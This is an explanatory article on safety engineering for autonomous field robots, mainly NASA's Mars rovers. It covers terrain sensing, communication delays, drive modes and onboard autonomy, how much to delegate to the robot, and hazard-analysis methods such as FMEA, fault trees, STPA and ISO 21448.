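# Safety engineering for autonomous robots in unstructured environments

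## What field robots are and why they are hard to make safe

A field robot works outdoors, underwater, underground or on another world, in places that people have not prepared for it. Examples include planetary rovers, vehicles that survey the sea beneath ice shelves, crawlers that inspect dams and pipelines, and small tracked machines that rescue teams send into buildings after an earthquake. Safety engineering for these robots means working out beforehand what could go wrong, limiting what the robot may attempt, and giving it ways to detect trouble and keep the damage from spreading.

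Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and engineers know a good deal about making those robots safe. Most of what they know depends on controlling the robot's surroundings. A field robot works in an unstructured environment, one that nobody has arranged for it and whose conditions its designers cannot fully list in advance.

### The fenced cell and the field

Nearly all the protection around a robot arm that welds car bodies comes from keeping people outside a steel fence while the arm moves, and from the fact that a stationary arm is harmless. The arm stands on a concrete floor, a fixture holds each car body in nearly the same position, and engineers know every object within reach because they put it there. Opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the motors, and brakes clamp the joints. Some production is lost until a technician walks over with spare parts and work resumes.

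A Mars rover can stop on firm ground and sit for weeks without coming to harm, but it has none of the other advantages of a robot work cell. Nobody has surveyed the ground at the scale of its wheels, no technician will ever reach it, and radio signals take minutes to travel between it and its operators.

Stopping may destroy an underwater vehicle beneath an ice shelf. Seawater absorbs radio waves within metres, so the vehicle has neither satellite positioning nor a radio link. Sound can carry messages, but they travel at only about 1.5 kilometres per second and each holds very little data. In open water, a submersible in trouble usually drops a weight and floats up to a ship. Under ice, it would float up against the underside of the shelf, where no ship can reach it, and its battery would run down.

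An inspection robot in a damaged building has drawings, but the collapse has made them inaccurate. A floor slab may look intact but have nothing supporting it. Concrete and steel weaken radio signals, so operators often run a cable behind the robot, which can snag. The robot may also endanger people by crossing rubble with a survivor underneath or by stopping in a corridor that is the only way out.

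Five problems recur in unstructured environments, to varying degrees: maps are incomplete, the strength of the ground isn't visible, communication is delayed or unavailable, repair is distant or impossible, and power and computing are scarce. Each makes the others worse. For example, operators on Earth could help a rover judge a doubtful slope if they had a live link to it, and a misjudgment would matter less if the rover were close enough to a workshop to be repaired.

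### Five rovers on Mars

The best-documented cases come from Mars, where NASA has landed five rovers. This is largely because the engineers who drive them, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, publish their failures as well as their successes. The operators count time in sols, which are Martian days of about 24 hours 40 minutes.

| Rover | Landed | End of mission | Distance driven |
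|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 1997, after 83 sols | 104 m |
| Spirit | 2004 | 2011 | 7.7 km |
| Opportunity | 2004 | 2018 | 45.16 km |
| Curiosity | 2012 | active | 36.9 km by May 2025 |
| Perseverance | 2021 | active | 45.22 km by 11 October 2026 |

Verma (2026), chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, announced Perseverance's total as the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), who are on the driving team, report the totals for Sojourner, Opportunity and Curiosity in *Roving on the Edge*. Curiosity's total is the distance its operators had commanded by that date, which differs a little from an odometer reading. Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover the distance Perseverance covered in five and a half (Universe Today). Perseverance drives itself most of the way using AutoNav, which picks a path around the obstacles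 its cameras detect.

### Ground without a map

The orbital map of Mars that the Perseverance team sent to the rover in December 2025 has a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, according to Maimone and colleagues. A rock the size of a football is too small to see on such a map, so the rover has to measure the ground as it drives.

A rover can measure distance by stereo vision, which uses the small difference between two photographs taken side by side. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length f (measured in pixels), an object that shifts by d pixels between the two pictures is at a distance Z = fB/d. With cameras 0.4 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rock 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels, and a rock 40 metres away by only 10. If the rover underestimates each shift by one pixel, it places the near rock at 10.3 metres, which hardly matters, but the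 far rock at 44.4 metres. Because estimates are less accurate for distant ground, a rover that needs a reliable map must keep taking pictures while it drives. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perseverance takes roughly one stereo pair for every metre.

A map of this kind records the shape of the ground but not its strength, and loose sand can have the same shape as firm soil. Rankin and colleagues explain that people on Earth therefore still have to mark possible sand traps by hand as keep-out zones, which the rover may not enter.

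People also misjudge terrain by its appearance. On its way up the rim of Jezero Crater, Perseverance had to climb a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that the team called Summerland Trail. According to Maimone and colleagues, the planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the surface closely resembled soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had already crossed. But this soil was far looser, and drives repeatedly ended early. More photographs of the same kind would not have helped much, because the difference was in how well the grains held together.

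Engineers measure this loss of traction as slip, the share of commanded wheel travel that does not move the robot over the ground. At a sandy place named Midtoya, the rover Perseverance recorded slip above 94 percent on slopes of about 20 degrees. At 94 percent slip, the wheels must turn through about 167 metres to move the rover 10 metres. At Perseverance's top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, that would take more than an hour instead of four minutes.

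A rover cannot detect slip by counting wheel turns, because its wheels turn whether or not they grip the ground. Perseverance therefore also measures its movement by visual odometry, in which software picks out features such as pebbles in one image, finds them again in the next, and works out how the camera moved in between. Up to sol 1710, this had worked 99.83 percent of the time. But that average covers both easy and hard ground, so it is a poor forecast of how well the system will work on the next hard patch. One 75-metre stretch with too few features to track accounted for 34 failures, 42 percent of all those in the mission.

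### Nobody to repair it

Wheels, motors and radios wear out or break, and nobody can repair them on Mars. Spirit sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA ended its mission two years later. Discover's *Why Mars Rovers Move So Slowly* recounts that Opportunity kept driving for years after trouble with two of its front wheels, until a dust storm ended its mission in 2018. The article also reports that Martian temperatures fall to minus 120 degrees Celsius at night and can reach 20 or 25 degrees during the day, and that Europe's planned Rosalind Franklin rover will have only 50 to 100 watts to turn its wheels, about what an incandescent light bulb draws.

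Because nobody can repair the robot, its designers give it backup parts and a way to switch to them. Any event that interrupts a command is a fault. Some faults are routine, such as reaching the end of the time allotted for a drive. After a serious fault, the robot should reach a safe state, which it can hold without further harm until someone or something decides what to do next.

A backup can lose strength without anyone noticing until it is needed. On 30 October 2026, the radio that the Perseverance rover uses to reach orbiting spacecraft stopped sending its regular ping to the main computer. After 25 missed pings, or roughly 100 seconds, the computer turned on the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode, with everything inessential off, according to Discover's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue*. The switch worked as designed, but engineers then found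 that the backup was transmitting at about half its expected power. Seventeen days earlier, Geo News (2026) had carried a statement by the project manager, Steven Lee, that all the rover's redundant systems were still available, and he had no reason to think otherwise.

Nobody can repair the rover's computer either, and it has to survive radiation. Mars has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, so charged particles reach the surface and can change a stored 1 into a 0 in a memory chip. Radiation-hardened processors have circuits designed to keep working under such hits, but they are slower than ordinary ones. Perseverance landed in 2021 with main processors that run at 133 megahertz, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary phone. Curiosity had the same model at the same clock rate in 2012. Perseverance also carries a commercial phone-type chip that runs more than 20 times as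 fast, but that chip's memory has already developed faults. Every safety check the rover makes while driving has to share this limited computing power with everything else the rover does.

### A day on Mars

Radio signals take between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, gives this delay as the reason nobody can steer a rover by joystick. If a driver on Earth saw a hazard in a picture from the rover and immediately sent an order to stop, the picture and the order would together spend 8 to 48 minutes in transit. At top speed, the rover would travel another 20 to 120 metres in that time.

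Operators exchange messages with the Perseverance rover about once per sol, or Martian day. Each cycle starts with data from the rover. After the day's drive, it photographs its new surroundings and sends the pictures, with readings from its motors and other systems, to a passing orbiter, which relays them to Earth. Perseverance can also transmit directly to Earth, but far more slowly.

Controllers need to know the spacecraft's condition and the surrounding terrain before they can properly begin planning, according to the book chapter *Mars Operations*. Engineers check where the rover ended up and whether anything is wrong with it, and scientists choose what to study. Planners then draw a route as a chain of waypoints, typically no more than 100 metres apart, mark the keep-out zones, and turn the result into commands. Software estimates how long the drive will take, and people review the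 commands before anyone sends them. Operators use the term "ground in the loop" for a step at which the robot waits for people to do this work.

Operators send the commands through NASA's network of large antennas, usually in the Martian morning. The rover then operates without human help. It warms its motors, drives, checks its motion, stops if a measurement passes a limit, takes its pictures and waits for the next orbiter. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes, its longest drive in a single sol, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Its average speed was about 2.6 centimetres per second. Operators can also send a plan for several sols at once, and in April 2022 Perseverance drove 699.9 metres over three sols with no human input to its path.

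Under this routine, a drive that stops after ten minutes, for whatever reason, usually leaves the rover parked until the next plan arrives. During a month of rapid travel across the crater floor in 2022, the team planned 27 drives and the rover carried out 24. Problems on board prevented two of the others, and a fault in software on Earth kept the third from being sent.

The people who review a drive afterwards also see only part of it. A 200-metre drive produces over 250 megabytes of images, more than the team wants to send over its link, so Rankin and colleagues normally retrieved every fifth pair.

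### Three kinds of loss

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against harm to people, loss of the robot, and loss of the mission. The mission is lost if the robot fails to do its task, whether or not it survives.

In the factory cell, harm to people outweighs every other loss, which is why the cell has a fence and a gate switch. The same is true in a damaged building, where a rescue team will readily sacrifice the robot, but a failed mission there can also hurt someone if the robot doesn't search a room with a survivor in it. Under an ice shelf, losing the robot means losing most of the mission too, because the vehicle carries most of its data home on board.

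Once a Mars rover has left Earth, there is nobody near enough for it to injure, so the remaining trade-off is between the robot and the mission. Spirit's operators lost the robot but kept all the data it had sent. In November 2026, Perseverance was in the opposite position. It was stable and in contact with Earth but doing no science. At the end of that month, Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars* found no official word that normal work had resumed. At Midtoya, the ground offered so little grip that the science team gave up a patch of bedrock it wanted to study, accepting a small but certain loss to the mission.

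A rough calculation can help with choices like that one. If a rover has 800 sols of work ahead of it and a shortcut would save 4 sols, the shortcut is worth taking only if it adds less than 4/800, or half a percent, to the chance of losing the rover. This comparison works because the gain and the loss are both measured in sols of work, and because both fall to the same team. Neither condition holds when a robot works near people. The person it might injure usually gains nothing from the time saved and has seldom agreed to the risk.

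## Deciding what the robot may do on its own

When a field robot could take a shortcut, either a person or the onboard software decides whether it is worth the risk. Before the robot sets out, engineers settle which of them decides by writing down its operating limits, meaning the actions it may take without a person's approval and the conditions in which it may take them.

### Writing down the scope

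A complete task description covers the goal, the permitted actions, the place, the weather and light conditions, the time and energy limits, and the events that return a decision to people. The robot or its operators need to be able to check each entry. For example, software can compare a rover's tilt reading with a limit of 25 degrees, but it cannot test whether the rover is "driving carefully on suitable ground".

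The table below fills in these entries for a long AutoNav drive by Perseverance. The details come from Rankin and colleagues, who planned the rapid traverse of 2022, and from Verma, Maimone and colleagues' *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, which covers the mission up to September 2024.

| Entry | Limits for a long AutoNav drive |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get as far along the chain of waypoints as time allows |
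| Permitted actions | Drive, steer around obstacles, stop |
| Place | Inside keep-in zones, outside keep-out zones, on slopes below AutoNav's tilt limit |
| Light | Sun high enough to stay out of the navigation cameras' view |
| Temperature | Motors and cameras within their working range, after heating or a late-morning start |
| Time | Up to 4 hours 15 minutes of planned driving in a sol during the 2022 traverse, with a halt for most radio passes |
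| Energy | Battery charge above a set minimum |
| Back to people | No safe path, too much doubt about position, or a measurement past its limit |

The last entry works only because the rover can stand still until someone answers. A vehicle under an ice shelf can't wait for a reply, so its operators have to choose a default action in advance, usually turning back, and reserve enough energy for the return.

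Suppose such a vehicle moves through the water at 1.5 metres per second, its battery lasts 24 hours, and its operators keep a fifth of the charge in reserve, leaving 19.2 hours. A current of 0.3 metres per second raises its speed over the ground to 1.8 metres per second on the way out and lowers it to 1.2 on the way back. To get home within 19.2 hours, it must turn around after about 7.7 hours. If its operators told it to turn after 9.6 hours, half the available time, the return would take 14.4 hours and the vehicle would arrive with an empty battery.

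### Why open ground is harder to describe than a road

Engineers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A simple one might be limited to divided motorways in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 100 kilometres per hour. This description can be short because road authorities already classify roads, limit gradients, paint lanes and keep the surface within a known range of grip. The car can check most of the conditions using a map, a clock and a few sensors.

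Nobody has sorted open ground into classes like these, and the property that matters is often hidden. On sols 896 and 897, two of Perseverance's steering motors stalled while its wheels pushed against rocks. Verma and colleagues concluded that only a small part of each rock was showing and the rest was held firmly in the ground. A limit on the height of visible rocks would not have kept the rover away from them.

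Engineers also have to consider conditions in combination, because a 20-degree slope may be easy on firm soil and impassable on loose sand. Just five properties, such as slope, soil, rock density, light and temperature, with four levels each, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Verma and colleagues count 143 AutoNav drives in the period they cover. Even if each drive had met a different combination, together they would have covered only 14 percent of the total.

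Engineers write limits in terms of something the robot can measure, as a proxy for the property they care about. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software, AutoNav, could not plan a path over ground tilted more than 16 degrees. Maimone and colleagues report that this limit came from a test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes. Tilt was a proxy for the risk of slipping. Because the limit assumed the worst soil everywhere, it was too strict on firm ground, but it still allowed nearly all the driving the team wanted on the crater floor for three years.

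### Four ways to drive

Perseverance has four drive modes, which differ in whether the rover assesses the terrain ahead and whether it may leave the path people drew. Verma and colleagues report the distance driven in each mode up to sol 1265, which gives each mode's share of the total.

| Mode | What the rover may decide | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID ALL | Which way to go around obstacles it detects and around keep-out zones | 22,332 m | 75.0% |
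| GUARDED | Whether to stop before an obstacle it detects, but not to go around it | 180 m | 0.6% |
| UNGUARDED | Nothing about the terrain ahead; it follows the path from Earth | 7,275 m | 24.4% |
| AVOID KOZ | Which way to go around keep-out zones, without examining the terrain | 0 m | 0% |

AVOID ALL uses AutoNav's full capabilities. Operators use it for ground they haven't seen up close, and UNGUARDED for ground they have. Planners build a three-dimensional model from the latest photographs, identify the hazards and simulate the wheels crossing the surface. In the 2022 traverse, they typically drew up to the first 30 metres of a day's drive themselves, then handed over to AutoNav. For two months in 2024, they drew the whole path in terrain where AutoNav could not find a route.

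GUARDED suits drives where only one route is acceptable. If the rover finds an obstacle, operators would rather hear about it than have the rover go around and arrive from an unexpected side. Operators had still not needed AVOID KOZ by sol 1710, because it is safe only if people have marked every hazard, and people who know the ground that well can usually draw the path too.

Rankin and colleagues report that autonomous driving made the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity as much as 4 to 10 times slower, and that operators used it for less than 7 percent of the rovers' driving. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can plan while its wheels turn. It averaged 92 metres per hour in AVOID ALL mode, where it chooses its own path around hazards, and 83 in UNGUARDED mode, where operators choose the path. Operators tend to take over at awkward spots, so the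 slower figure doesn't mean that they choose worse paths. But they no longer give up much speed by letting the rover look for hazards.

Verma and colleagues also state that Perseverance has driven over 90 percent of its distance autonomously, although AVOID ALL accounts for only 75 percent. Their total of 90.9 percent also includes GUARDED driving and 4,554 metres (15.3 percent) of UNGUARDED driving during which the rover tracked its position by visual odometry and mapped the terrain. During those 4,554 metres, about one-sixth of the "autonomous" distance, the rover could not alter the path that people had drawn, and it did not use its map to decide whether to stop.

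*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives a third figure, reporting that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The word "evaluated" would also cover driving in which AutoNav assessed the ground but did not choose the path.

The failure rate depends on which distance is used to calculate it. If AutoNav chose a bad path five times by sol 1265, the rate would be one bad path per 4.5 kilometres that it planned. Using the larger "autonomous" distance would give one per 5.4 kilometres and make the software look safer than it was.

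### Zones, waypoints and time limits

Even in AVOID ALL, people decide roughly where the rover goes. They set the waypoints and draw a circle around each to show how close the rover must get. Keep-in zones mark the ground the rover may use between waypoints, and keep-out zones exclude craters and sand traps. For two demonstration drives in December 2025, a vision-language model drafted the waypoints, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

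Within these boundaries, AutoNav can change the rover's route substantially. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) describes how the rover crossed Snowdrift Peak, a field of boulders. The straight route measured 520 metres. Perseverance drove 759 metres, or 46 percent more, and much of the extra distance came from going around rocks too small to see from orbit. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving. Tyler Del Sesto, who works on AutoNav, estimated that Curiosity would have taken 12 sols longer.

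A zone is only as good as the rover's knowledge of where it is. Errors in position build up as it drives, so the software keeps an estimate of the possible error and enlarges the keep-out zones by that amount. It shrinks the keep-in zones in the same way. If a corridor between two keep-out zones is W metres wide, the rover is w metres wide, and the possible error grows by a fraction u of the distance driven, the corridor closes after

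D = (W − w) / 2u

metres. For a 12-metre corridor, a 3-metre rover and an error of 1 percent, that is 450 metres.

This happened on sol 385, the third sol of a weekend plan. The route led between two crater rims, with keep-out zones on both sides to keep the rover out of the craters. Perseverance had driven about 470 metres since the plan began, and the enlarged zones now blocked the gap, so it stopped after 14 metres that day. The planners had expected this, and a person on Earth could then match new photographs to the orbital map and reset the error. In February 2026 Perseverance twice did the matching itself, which takes its software about two minutes, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*.

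Time limits end most drives. Operators set a cut-off for each AutoNav drive, and the rover keeps going until it reaches that limit. Of the 24 drives in the 2022 traverse, an upcoming radio pass determined the planned length of 14, and the low Sun determined the length of eight. A science observation limited one drive, and terrain limited the other, on sol 385.

Some drives crossed several of these cut-offs without anyone checking the rover's position in between. During the record three-sol drive of 699.9 metres, planners didn't know where the rover had stopped on the previous sol. They sent the old route again with new waypoints added to the end. The rover had stored the number of the leg it was on, so it resumed from there. The same keep-out zones applied wherever it started.

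### Choosing rocks to study

Perseverance often has time left after a drive before its next commands arrive. It could use that time to study rocks with SuperCam, which fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light from the vapour, but people can't choose a rock until they have seen the photographs. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that chooses one on board the rover.

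*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rover chooses a target for SuperCam to measure. The rover takes a stereo pair of images. AEGIS finds edges, joins them into outlines and treats each outline as a possible rock. It measures the size, brightness, shape and distance of each, discards those that fail its filters, and ranks the rest. SuperCam then measures the top-ranked candidate. People set the filters and the ranking, and choose where the camera points.

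SuperCam's laser can turn rock into plasma and damage the rover, and pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun can ruin it. AEGIS is therefore not allowed to choose a target near the Sun or one where the beam would pass through the rover or a margin around it. It also can't use a target if the rover has driven or moved its arm since AEGIS chose it, because either could put hardware in the way. Separate software on the rover checks every command and refuses unsafe ones. By September 2024 it had never had to refuse a command from AEGIS, so nobody had seen it catch an AEGIS mistake on Mars.

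Over 83 sols in 2024, SuperCam made this kind of measurement on 112 targets, and AEGIS chose 56 of them. AEGIS chose every target in 12 of the 48 plans. These counts don't show whether its rocks were as interesting as the ones people picked, but most of the time that AEGIS used would otherwise have produced no rock measurements.

AEGIS's failures have had minor consequences. When rocks are few and small, it sometimes selects a patch of soil. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with the camera tilted up towards the Sun, and AEGIS rejected every target in the badly lit picture. The team lost an observation and pointed the camera away from the west on later drives.

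### Rearranging the day

Perseverance uses more power while awake than its generator supplies, so it has to sleep for part of each sol. Planners used to give each activity a fixed start time and enough time for the worst case. If a drive ended early, the rover stayed awake with nothing to do.

Since October 2023 an onboard planner has adjusted the rover's schedule. JPL engineers describe a system in which people send a file listing mandatory and optional activities and which ones depend on others. The planner decides when to run them, heat the motors and put the rover to sleep. It revises the schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or runs noticeably long or short, and about once an hour in between. It may not add its own drives or experiments, start an activity whose conditions aren't met, or run an optional activity unless there is energy to spare.

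On sol 1250, motors in the arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the team expected from its models or past experience. Under the old system, the first arm movement would have failed and the team would have lost two planning cycles. Instead, the planner waited for the motors to warm up, and the rover completed both the arm work and a later drive.

Verma and colleagues estimate that in its first year the planner saved about 10 percent of the energy the generator produced. Only half of that went into extra or faster work, because the battery was often too full to store the rest. Drives that started earlier or ran later still added nearly 800 metres. The team made these estimates itself, and concedes that nobody can say accurately what the rover would have done under the old system.

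*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols (almost two years) and revised its schedule 10,688 times, about 16 times per sol. In an informal analysis of the last 300 or so sols, 96 percent of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's work. Operators had gone back to the old system only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars.

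### A decision kept on Earth

Wind and radiation alter the surface of a rock, so Perseverance grinds away a patch before examining the rock underneath. It presses its drill against the rock with a force of 350 newtons, grinds the patch and blows off the dust with nitrogen. The arm then has to bring two of its instruments close to the patch, PIXL to within 2.55 centimetres and SHERLOC to within 4.8 centimetres.

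The team always has the rover send pictures to Earth before it places its instruments on a freshly ground patch. Grinding leaves the patch lower than the surrounding rock and ringed with debris, and nobody can predict the new shape to within the few centimetres available. Occasionally the rock breaks, as on sol 562, when abrading a target called Chiniak fractured the rock so badly that its surface was no longer suitable for the instruments.

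A rough calculation shows why people still wait. Suppose waiting takes one sol, and a collision would destroy an instrument with 100 sols of work left. Placing the instrument without looking first is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 percent. Perseverance had made 32 abraded patches by sol 1266, and at least one of them, Chiniak, was not safe. Even if all 32 had been safe, that record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of an unsafe patch was below about 9 percent.

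A tool called Target Wizard cut the time needed to check whether a rock was suitable from hours to seconds, which helped reduce an abrasion from three planning cycles to two. The engineers also accepted a smaller allowance for error in where the drill would land, but only in checks where a mistake would waste an observation or stop the activity. Checks that protect the hardware kept the full allowance. The first six abrasions under the new procedure all succeeded, and people still looked at every patch before the instruments went in.

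### Choosing how much to delegate

Engineers can consider each decision in a task separately. Steering around a rock and placing an instrument on it can follow different rules, even if both are in the same day's plan.

Engineers start by comparing how soon harm could occur with how soon a person could respond. A Mars rover at top speed reaches a hazard one metre ahead in 24 seconds, while an exchange with Earth takes several minutes even when the planets are closest. The rover must therefore at least be able to stop on its own. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for a robot travelling under ice, the robot needs another action it can take without asking.

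How much the robot may decide on its own should also depend on whether its mistakes can be undone. When the worst result is a wasted observation or a lost afternoon, the robot can choose, and engineers can learn from its mistakes. When a mistake could destroy an instrument or injure someone, and there is time, a person should decide. If there isn't time, the robot should choose only among actions that a separate check can accept or reject.

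Finally, a robot's good record counts for little if the terrain or the task has changed, so operators should start with limited autonomy and extend it as evidence comes in. Perseverance's team tested AEGIS on Mars for about two months, then used it with standard settings, and allowed adjustable settings only about eight months after that.

| Decision | Can it wait for people? | Can a mistake be undone? | Is it familiar? | Who decides |
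|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path around a rock | Yes, but the drive ends | Usually | Yes | Robot, inside zones |
| Laser target after a drive | Yes, but spare time goes unused | Only an observation is lost | Yes | Robot, with hardware checks |
| Instrument on a fresh abrasion | Yes, for one planning cycle | Perhaps not | Each patch differs | People |
| When to turn back under ice | No | No | Often not | A rule set before the dive |
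| Crossing rubble above a possible survivor | Yes, if the cable works | No | No | People; no crossing without contact |

If a decision can't wait, can't be undone and is new, no level of delegation makes it acceptable. Engineers have to change the task so that the decision doesn't arise, for example by choosing a shorter route for a robot that travels under ice.

Operating the robot then shows whether they set the scope of its autonomy well. The scope was probably too wide if stops for slip, tilt or motor current become common, or if drives repeatedly end on ground that planners called easy, as they did on Summerland Trail. It was probably too narrow if the robot refuses ground that people then safely drive it across by manual control, or if budgets go unused. In the year to September 2024, Perseverance's battery never came within 12 percent of the lowest charge its operators allowed. Verma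 and colleagues say this margin is equivalent to almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 metres.

Relaxing a robot's safety limit to fix one problem can expose another. Perseverance's first two drives towards the crater rim stopped short because the slope exceeded AutoNav's tilt limit, so on sol 1246 operators raised the limit to 24 degrees. AutoNav no longer rejected the slope, but between sols 1251 and 1264, four out of five drives stopped early because the wheels were slipping too much.

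## Finding the hazards and setting the margins

Perseverance tilted steeply and slipped heavily on its way to the crater rim. Both are signs of the same hazard, a rover sliding on a slope. Before engineers can choose limits for this hazard, they have to do a hazard analysis to work out how a slide could start, what would let it continue and how much damage it could do.

A slope on Mars can harm a rover in only a few ways. The rover can tip over, slide into a rock or a crater, or dig in its wheels until it is stuck. There are too many combinations of slope and soil to list, so engineers start from the harm or from the machine, which they know far better than the ground, and work out which conditions could cause harm.

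### Going through the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail and work out what would happen next. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The scores in this table are invented.

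| Part | Failure | Effect on a slope | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt sensor | Reads 5 degrees low | Rover climbs ground that is too steep | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Wheel brake | Doesn't grip | Rover creeps downhill after stopping | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Visual odometry | Finds too few features | Rover can't measure slip | 6 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
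| Drive motor | Loses power | Rover drags one wheel and veers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

The products can be misleading because a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense. A rare failure that destroys the rover might score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, while a frequent nuisance scores 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. So sensible teams look at every high-severity failure, whatever its product.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good for finding individual parts that need a backup. But engineers using it usually consider one failure at a time, and they don't consider hazards that arise when every part works. For example, Perseverance slipped on Summerland Trail, the hill where loose soil kept ending its drives early, although every part of the rover was working.

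### Working back from the harm

To draw a fault tree, engineers write the harm at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. They join events with AND if all of them have to happen and with OR if one is enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

Suppose a rover slides into a crater only if it meets loose ground near the rim and fails to stop in time. It fails to stop if visual odometry loses track, so that the software can't measure slip, or if the brakes don't hold. If the chances on one drive are 5 percent for loose ground, 1 percent for visual odometry losing track and 0.1 percent for the brakes failing, the chance of a slide is about 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.00055, or one drive in 1,800.

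That multiplication is valid only if the events are independent, and here they probably aren't, because smooth sand gives the wheels little grip and the cameras few features to follow. If visual odometry loses track 20 percent of the time on loose ground, the chance of the slide rises to about one drive in 100. The estimate that assumed independence would then be too low by a factor of 18, even if the tree were correct.

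Investigators also use such trees after an accident. UNOLS's *Nereus Failure Analysis Report Outline* describes the plan for the inquiry into the loss of the deep-sea robot Nereus. Investigators would draw a tree of possible causes, estimate the likelihood of each event and list the ten most likely failures. UNOLS is an association of American institutions that use and run research ships.

### Looking for unsafe commands

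Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even if no part breaks. Engineers first diagram who or what controls what. For a rover, operators set limits for the navigation software, the software sends commands to a motor controller, and the controller works the wheels and brakes. Measurements pass in the opposite direction. The engineers then check each command for four ways it could be unsafe.

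| How a command can be unsafe | Example on a slope |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The wheels dig in, but the slip estimate is missing and nothing stops them |
| It comes in the wrong conditions | The rover turns on the spot in loose soil and slides sideways |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The wheels stop after the slide has begun |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller stops holding a motor before the brake has gripped |

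Perseverance had the problem in the last row. After ordering a brake to close, its software holds the motor for a set time and then releases it. On sol 1108 a steering motor turned about another 100 degrees after release, and Verma and colleagues found similar movement in data from six earlier drives. The hold time was 110 milliseconds, based on a limit for Curiosity. Perseverance has fewer brake circuits, so each one controls a pair of brakes, and one brake closing can delay the other. In tests on Earth a single brake nearly always closed in time, but a pair sometimes did not. The team measured the longest delays and raised the hold time to 250 milliseconds on sol 1213.

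Someone checking one brake at a time could easily have passed every brake. An engineer using STPA would have asked whether motor control might end too soon, but would still have needed to measure paired brakes to find out.

STPA has no step for estimating probability, so a team can finish with hundreds of scenarios and no ranking. The team also has to know enough about the environment to fill in the table, but an analyst could write "the rover keeps climbing in soil that is too loose" without knowing where on Mars such soil lies.

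### When nothing is broken

For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses harm of the Summerland Trail kind. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covering hazards that arise when a function works as designed but isn't good enough for the conditions. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from electronic faults.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. AutoNav's weakness on a slope is that stereo vision measures the shape of the ground but not its strength. The triggering condition is loose soil that looks firm. Engineers can respond by improving the function, restricting where the robot uses it or adding a way to detect trouble in time. On Perseverance, operators mark suspected sand as a keep-out zone, and a slip check stops the rover in sand they missed.

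The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or its limits, and test to find unknown ones. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A carmaker can support that argument with millions of kilometres of driving, but Perseverance had made only 143 AutoNav drives by September 2024.

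In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If engineers sort N drives by type of ground, and n types have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next drive will be on a new type is roughly n/N. With six such types in 150 drives, it is about 4 percent. The estimate works only if the next drive is in the same sort of area as the others, so it no longer applies when a rover leaves a crater floor and starts up the rim.

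### Turning a hazard into a number

A robot can act on a hazard only if engineers express it as a limit on something the robot measures or estimates. They set that limit short of the point where harm begins, with a margin for whatever they are unsure of.

A rover near a crater might estimate its own position with a typical error (one standard deviation, or sigma) of 0.6 metres, and its map might have a typical error of 0.8 metres. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 metre. Engineers who allow three sigma, plus half a metre for sliding after the wheels stop, would draw the keep-out boundary 3.5 metres from the crater's edge. If the errors follow a bell curve, a rover that stops at the boundary and slides the full half-metre would go over the edge about once in 740 times. With an allowance of 1.5 sigma, the boundary would be 2 metres from the edge, and the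 rover would go over about once in 15 times.

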